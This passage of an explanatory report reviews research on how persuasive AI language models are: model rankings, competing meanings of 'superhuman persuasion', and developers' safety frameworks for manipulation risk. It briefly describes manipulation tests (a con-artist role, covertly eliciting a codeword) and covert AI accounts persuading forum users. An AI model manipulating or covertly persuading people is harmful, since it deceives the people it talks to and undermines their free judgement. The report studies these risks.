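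Claim density alone does not easily explain the coached debaters' results. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54 per cent increase, which implies a rise from about 3 claims to 4.6. The constrained AI made about 12 claims and was just as persuasive as the debaters. Yet when the AI went from 12 claims to 37, roughly a tripling, its effect rose by 4.2 pp. At the same rate per proportional increase, going from 4.6 to 12 should add about 3.6 pp, well outside the interval for the difference between the constrained AI and the debaters. Human claims may have been more persuasive than the AI's, or the debaters may have had some other advantage that made up for making fewer claims.

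Chen and colleagues challenge this more directly. They tested the information prompt that had worked best in the 707-issue study and found that, overall, it was no better than simply asking the model to persuade. They also had an AI rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Suggesting concrete actions was strongly associated with larger shifts in attitude, but heavy use of sources and numbers was not. The shifts may have led to the suggestions, because a chatbot is more likely to suggest writing to a politician once the listener has started to agree. The prompt result is firmer because the researchers assigned the prompts at random.

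### Do the same models always win?

Model rankings seem fairly stable across political issues, but much less stable when the instructions or the task change. Chen and colleagues tested how well seven models persuaded 19,145 people on the minimum wage and on tuition fees for unauthorised immigrants. In their second experiment, each model argued against the participant's existing view. The table shows the effect, in percentage points, on the share of people who supported the side the AI argued for.

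| Model | Tuition | Minimum wage | Basic instructions | Told to use information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.8 | 14.5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.2 | 13.6 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 12.0 | 10.7 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The four models finished in the same order on both issues, which would happen by chance one time in 24. In the researchers' first experiment, with older models, Claude came first on both issues and only the bottom two models swapped places. The researchers conclude that a model's persuasiveness carries over between issues. That is reasonable, though they tested only two issues and the middle two models were nearly tied.

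Changing the instructions affected the models' ranking much more. GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four with basic instructions and the least persuasive when told to use information, so which model was most persuasive depended on the prompt. Claude and Grok did slightly better with the information prompt, but the differences could be chance. The drop for OpenAI's models is more convincing because GPT-4.1 also dropped in the first experiment.

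How persuasive a model is can also depend on which side it argues. In the conspiracy-theory experiments by Costello's team, three newer models argued both sides. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of the three at raising belief and the worst at lowering it, while Gemini 3 Pro was the reverse. With only three models, this could easily be luck.

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compared many more tasks by running nine published automated tests on the same 15 models. In most of the tests, the listener was another AI. The tasks included persuading a simulated person to eat less meat, playing a con artist who asks for donations, and getting the listener to say a codeword without noticing.

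Seven models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Among the eight tests that gave repeatable results, the average correlation between two tests' rankings of the models was 0.25. Noise can't explain much of the disagreement, because correcting for it raised the average only to 0.29.

If every pair of tests correlates at 0.25, the average of eight tests would rank models with a reliability of about 0.73, by the formula from the first section. A developer could therefore publish a fairly reliable overall persuasion score that would poorly predict how a model does on any particular task.

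Part of the disagreement comes from refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every codeword game and scored zero. In a test that asked models to argue for false claims, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim 64 per cent of the time instead of defending it. When it did defend the claim, it succeeded 91 per cent of the time, against 63 per cent for the median model. A low score can reflect unwillingness, as GPT-5.2's did with conspiracy theories. This problem rarely arises with paid human persuaders. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that leaving out direct refusals and empty replies raised the average correlation to 0.34.

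The five tests of honest argument correlated with one another much more strongly, at 0.56, while the three tests of manipulation did not correlate with each other or with any other test. The honest-argument results look like a general factor for rational persuasion, though much of it may be general capability. The team scored each model on standard tests of knowledge and instruction-following. One persuasion test, which asked models to win a listener over to a subjective opinion, ranked them in almost the same order as those scores did. Its correlation with the meat-eating test fell from 0.56 to about zero once the team controlled for capability.

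Rankings were similar across tests mostly because small models finished near the bottom of almost all of them. Among the five most advanced models, which the team ran through their providers' services, the average correlation between tests was zero, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.19. A ranking of only five models could easily change, and AI listeners may respond differently from people. On this evidence, though, knowing which of the strongest models won one test would not help predict which would win another.

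## Is "superhuman persuasion" a coherent target?

If no AI model wins every test of persuasion, anyone who calls AI's persuasion superhuman has to say at which tasks, and compared with whom. People use the phrase for at least four standards:

- Above average: the system persuades better than the average person.
- Best all-rounder: across a set of tasks, the system's average beats that of every individual human in the comparison.
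- Unbeaten: for each issue, audience and medium, the system does at least as well as the best human at that combination.
- Irresistible: the system can move almost anyone to almost anything.

The list runs from weakest to strongest. A system that matches or beats the best human at every task must have an average at least as high as any one human's, and humans have almost no room to do better than an irresistible system. But a system can meet a weaker standard without meeting a stronger one. If the best human moves listeners by 12 percentage points at some task, a system that moves them by 13 is unbeaten at that task but still far from irresistible.

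### Three specialists

Suppose a debater is best at changing views on policy, a canvasser at winning signatures and a preacher at winning converts. The table gives invented effects, in percentage points, for these three people and two imaginary AI systems.

| Persuader | Policy views | Signatures | Converts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debater | 12 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Canvasser | 3 | 12 | 3 | 6 |
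| Preacher | 3 | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| Steady system | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Switching system | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The steady system is a better all-rounder than any specialist, since its average is 50% higher than any of theirs. But a specialist beats it at every task, so a charity that only wants signatures would do better to hire the canvasser. The switching system's average is double the specialists', although it only matches the best specialist at each task.

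The steady system's lead also depends on the mix of tasks. If a share *w* of the work is about policy views, the debater averages 12*w* + 3(1 − *w*), which is higher than the steady system's 9 when *w* is more than two thirds. Before calling any system the best all-rounder, people have to agree on a list of tasks and how much each one counts.

"Superhuman persuasion" could mean outperforming the person with the best average across issues, or being unbeaten by anyone on any issue. These standards are equivalent if persuasiveness is one general ability, but they differ if people specialise. In the first section's worked example, general ability and specialities each had a variance of 4. Noise aside, the best all-rounder among 100 such persuaders would average about 5.3 pp above the mean across ten issues, while the best score on each issue, usually from different people, would be about 7.1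 pp above it. A system that matched the best all-rounder would need to gain another 1.8 pp to be unbeaten.

### Which standards AI has met

AI is clearly more persuasive than the average person in typed conversation, where it outperformed randomly chosen members of the public by 8.2 percentage points. Calling this superhuman is odd, because roughly half of all people are also more persuasive than average.

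The evidence that AI is the best all-round persuader is good but narrow. In the expert comparison by Hackenburg's team, none of the 318 estimates for individual humans was above AI's average across ten British political issues. However, the estimates were statistically shrunk, which would have hidden most of an exceptional persuader's lead.

An early version of *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) also included a check without shrinkage. Three of the 318 scores beat AI's average by a margin that would be statistically significant on its own. If everyone had been exactly as persuasive as AI, chance would have produced about 16. The check therefore gives no sign of a sizeable group of people who beat AI, but it could have missed one or two. With the noise figure used earlier and 18 conversations per person, someone with a true effect of 18 pp, about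 4 pp ahead of AI, would pass only about one time in three.

The 275 people behind those estimates also aren't the most persuasive people alive. If the public's true abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 pp, about one person in 50,000 is at least as persuasive as AI, and a country with 50 million adults has about a thousand of them. If the standard deviation is 0.7 pp, almost certainly nobody is. Bell curves are unreliable this far from the average, so it's hard to say whether AI has passed every living human even at this one task.

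Nobody has shown that AI is at least as persuasive as every human. On each issue, the Hackenburg team compared AI with human persuaders as a group, not with the best human, and AI's smallest lead was 3.0 percentage points. When AI had to write at human speed and length, it only matched the coached debaters.

Finding the best human at each task would be hard, because the person with the highest of many noisy scores may just have been lucky. Researchers would have to pick the winner from one batch of conversations and then measure that person again in a new batch. They would also have to decide how finely to divide the audience. A system could match or beat every human at persuading each broad group of people, yet be less persuasive than a close relative with almost every individual listener.

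AI is far from irresistible. About half of the people who initially opposed a policy still didn't support it after talking to AI, even though they had nothing to lose by changing their minds. Two systems also can't both be irresistible when they argue opposite sides. If one urges a family to sell their house and the other urges them to keep it, at most one can succeed. At best, a system can be irresistible when no equally persuasive system is arguing the other side.

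The standard also depends on what counts as persuasion. Some people who discuss "superpersuasion" include blackmail, bribery and drugs. Those methods could influence more people, but the definition at the start of this report requires that the listener have some freedom to refuse. A system that got its way through blackmail would be dangerous, but that would not make it superhuman at persuasion under this definition.

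### A claim that got narrower

Hackenburg and colleagues became more careful about the standard they claimed AI had met. The early version of their paper concluded that AI was a better conversational persuader than "the most prepared, incentivized, and expert humans we could recruit". The current version has "in text-based dialogue" in its title, and its conclusion covers only typed conversation and the experts the team tested.

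The main results on attitudes hardly changed between the versions, but the current one adds caveats. The experts did not include salespeople, negotiators or politicians, all the persuaders were strangers to their listeners, and the ban on pasting text may have slowed the humans down. The current version also adds the follow-up survey, in which most of the effect had faded. The revised claim is that AI is a better all-round persuader than a particular set of people, in one medium, shortly after the conversation. The evidence supports this well, but the claim is much narrower than the first title suggests.

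### Adding up human strengths

A commenter in a 2026 forum discussion argued that superhuman persuasion must be possible because humans collectively come close to it already. Some salespeople, politicians and cult leaders can talk certain people into almost anything. Each fails with most people, but most people would be persuaded by at least one such person. The commenter concluded that a system with all their abilities combined could persuade most people most of the time.

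The commenter called this combination the convex hull of human ability. Strictly, a convex hull contains only weighted averages. An equal mix of the three specialists scores 6 at every task, and no mix scores 12 at all three. The argument depends on getting the best score at each task, as the switching system does.

To get those scores, the system has to choose the right specialist to imitate. If it chooses correctly with probability *q*, it averages 12*q* + 3(1 − *q*). Guessing at random gives 6, no better than any of the specialists, and it has to be right more than two thirds of the time to beat the steady system. It is easy to tell a request for a signature from an argument about policy, but much harder to predict which approach will move a particular listener. Political professionals were barely better than chance at predicting which messages would work, and GPT-4's tailored messages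 did worse than its generic ones on two issues out of four. A system that can adjust to a listener's replies may do better.

The claim that most people could be persuaded by someone also needs evidence. Suppose twenty great persuaders could each win over a tenth of the population. If their successes are independent, at least one of them would persuade 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent, of people. If they all persuade the same tenth, the share is 10 per cent. The real share is presumably in between. In the conspiracy-theory experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their views more whichever side it argued, which suggests some people are easier to persuade in general.

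Even a tenth may be too high. People who join a cult have often gone looking for something like it, so a leader's success with them is weak evidence of how well the leader would persuade a random sample of adults. A preacher's influence also comes partly from having a congregation and knowing its members for years, advantages a machine can't get by copying the sermons.

The argument shows that a system could be unbeaten without any skill that humans lack. It doesn't show that the system would be irresistible, because that depends on how little the persuaders' audiences overlap. A campaign that employs all three specialists and always sends the right one matches the switching system's scores. By that standard some organisations are superhuman, so it would make sense to compare AI with good teams as well as with individuals.

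### One rank for a family of skills

Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought in October 2026, treats persuasion as a "loose family of abilities" rather than one well-defined skill. The family includes winning arguments, grabbing attention, building relationships, deceiving people and inventing religions. Linch describes four levels of ability: the median human, the median professional at their own job, the peak human, and superhuman. Linch's best guess is that current AI falls between the first two.

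Linch accepts that AI beat the experts in the laboratory, but gives more weight to how little AI persuasion seems to have changed the world so far, and points out that the fundraising experiment involved only fractions of a pound. Linch also sees reasons to think that experiments understate what AI can do. In OpenAI's own tests, contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. The covert Zurich accounts that used the same model on the forum reached the 98th. Even a simple ranking against humans seems to depend heavily on whether researchers measure how people rate an argument or whether it changes their minds.

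Linch names different peak humans for different jobs, such as Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai for diplomacy and Bill Clinton for in-person political conversation. A superhuman system would be meaningfully better than people like these in several important respects. Matching them in those respects would not be enough, but the system could still be worse than them in others.

If persuasion is a loose family of skills, a single rank for it is an average, and people who agree about every test result can still disagree about the average. Suppose AI is better than nearly all professionals at typed argument and worse than most people at keeping a friend. "Between the median person and the median professional" might be a reasonable average, but it would lead someone planning a chat campaign to underestimate AI and someone worried about lonely users to overestimate it. Much of Linch's disagreement with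 the Hackenburg team is of this kind, because they are rating different sets of skills. Linch's real-world evidence also depends on how many people AI reaches.

AI could also overtake humans if persuasiveness is many separate skills. It could pass the best humans at typed argument, then at fundraising, then at speech, without any general factor behind it. Or a system that is good at choosing could pick the right skill for each occasion. But the lack of a general factor makes forecasting harder. When the rankings from different tests agree as little as they did for AI models, knowing that AI has passed the experts at one task is little help in predicting when it will pass them at the next.

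### Does a noisy task have a low ceiling?

Persuasion may also leave little room for skill. No one can be superhuman at noughts and crosses, because ordinary people already play it perfectly. Chess and mathematics leave room for great skill, but they have clear rules and reliable feedback. Persuasion lacks both, and listeners push back. Sceptics add that most famous politicians rose to power only once or twice, which may show that they suited their moment. They also argue that beyond a fairly low level of skill, salespeople succeed mostly by finding the right customers and making many attempts.

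A difference in skill can be large even when noise makes it hard to see. Suppose two persuaders differ by 8 percentage points, about AI's lead over the public, and each conversation has the noise variance of 200 used earlier. If each has one conversation, the better persuader gets the larger shift only about 66 per cent of the time. If each has 100, the better persuader gets the larger average shift almost every time. A company that runs a million conversations can therefore rely on a difference that a person arguing with a few friends may never notice.

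The narrow spread among humans is also not good evidence of a low ceiling. The estimated standard deviations of 0.7 and 2 pp suggest that most people persuade about equally well, and elite debaters led the public by only 3.6 pp. But AI's lead over the public is between 4 and 12 of those standard deviations. Human persuaders were well below what was possible in typed conversation, perhaps because they can only type so fast and seldom learn whose mind they changed.

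That lack of feedback may be an obstacle for AI too, since developers can't train a skill that they can't measure. But Hackenburg's team made models more persuasive by training them on tens of thousands of past conversations. The doubters' best point is that listeners adapt. People who learn to recognise AI's style may stop reading, and the experiments mostly measured participants' early encounters with an AI that was trying to persuade them. If resistance grows as AI becomes more skilled, the gains in persuasion could be small.

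### How developers define the danger

AI companies' safety policies depend on when a model becomes dangerous, so the companies have had to choose a standard. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined four levels of persuasion risk, mostly by comparison with human persuasion. At the Low level, a model is as persuasive as a low-quality article. At Medium, it matches a newspaper op-ed or a conversation with a typical person, and at High, a "country-wide change agent". At Critical, which OpenAI called a "superhuman persuasive threat", it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

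OpenAI committed to release only models that scored Medium or lower after safeguards, and to stop developing any that scored Critical. The thresholds, which it described as speculative, skip the two middle standards. A system could out-argue every expert in typed conversation and still be far from able to persuade nearly everyone. It would be past Medium, but whether it had reached High would depend on how researchers compared it with a country-wide change agent, much of whose influence comes from fame and a large following.

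In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. By then its recent models had reached the Medium risk level for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits tracked categories to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

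OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit, and argued that many of the problems it raises need society-wide solutions. The company would instead rely on rules against using its products for political campaigning and on investigating misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue. The decision is easier to defend for the persuasion that existed in 2025 than for an irresistible system, because OpenAI had written that a Critical model could be a weapon for controlling nation-states, which would surely cause severe harm.

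OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026 under the name of harmful manipulation, which its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists as a systemic risk. The company wrote the framework to meet Californian and European rules. The category covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The framework sets out three levels of capability for each of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. The Preparedness Framework still applies too, as OpenAI (2026) said at the same time that it "remains the foundation" of the company's approach.

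Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation doesn't compare models with humans. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced it as a critical capability level, the point at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse the model to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind (2026) called the level exploratory. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* still lists harmful manipulation as a form of misuse that could lead to large-scale harm. It adds a lower tier of warning levels for some risks, but not for manipulation.

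| Policy | What counts as dangerous | Standard it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023, Medium | Matches typical human content | About average |
| OpenAI, 2023, High | Matches a country-wide change agent | Matches an exceptional human |
| OpenAI, 2023, Critical | Moves almost anyone against their interest | Irresistible |
| OpenAI, 2025 | No persuasion threshold | None |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Manipulation campaigns, with no capability levels | None |
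| Google, 2026 | Manipulation that could cause large-scale harm | None, since it measures harm |

Google DeepMind's approach makes sense for a safety policy because harm depends on reach as well as skill. A system could also be superhuman at selling books without endangering anyone. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind says in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* that the same abilities could persuade people to eat better.

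The company's experiments follow the same logic. It told Axios that its new tests included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025), but the nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro compared the AI with one-sided cards, not with human persuaders. Results like these can't show whether a model is superhuman. They also depend heavily on judgement, because somebody has to decide how much change is substantial. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter review, welcomes the April update but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

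### Altman's forecast

On 25 October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He added that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes", as Lee (2023) reported in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. He didn't define either milestone.

Altman's forecast has held up by the weaker standards. Less than three years after he made it, AI was an above-average persuader and the best all-rounder in the typed conversations that researchers tested, while no system was yet superhuman across the board. If he meant an unbeaten or irresistible persuader, the forecast is still unresolved.

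The order he predicted is also a safer bet than it sounds. If general intelligence includes the ability to persuade, a system that is superhuman at everything is superhuman at persuasion, so persuasion can't come second and the forecast can be wrong only about "well before". The forecast is riskier if being superhuman in general means having the best average across many abilities, because a system could then get there while still being an ordinary persuader. Some sceptics expect something like this, arguing that humans should be harder to beat at persuasion than at mathematics because evolution has shaped them far more for persuading one another.

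Altman's concern seems to have moved away from skilful persuaders. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover. Accidental influence falls outside the definition of persuasion used here, which requires intent, and a chatbot could have it without being superhuman by any of the four standards. A slight, unintended bias in answers that hundreds of millions of people read every week could be enough to influence them.
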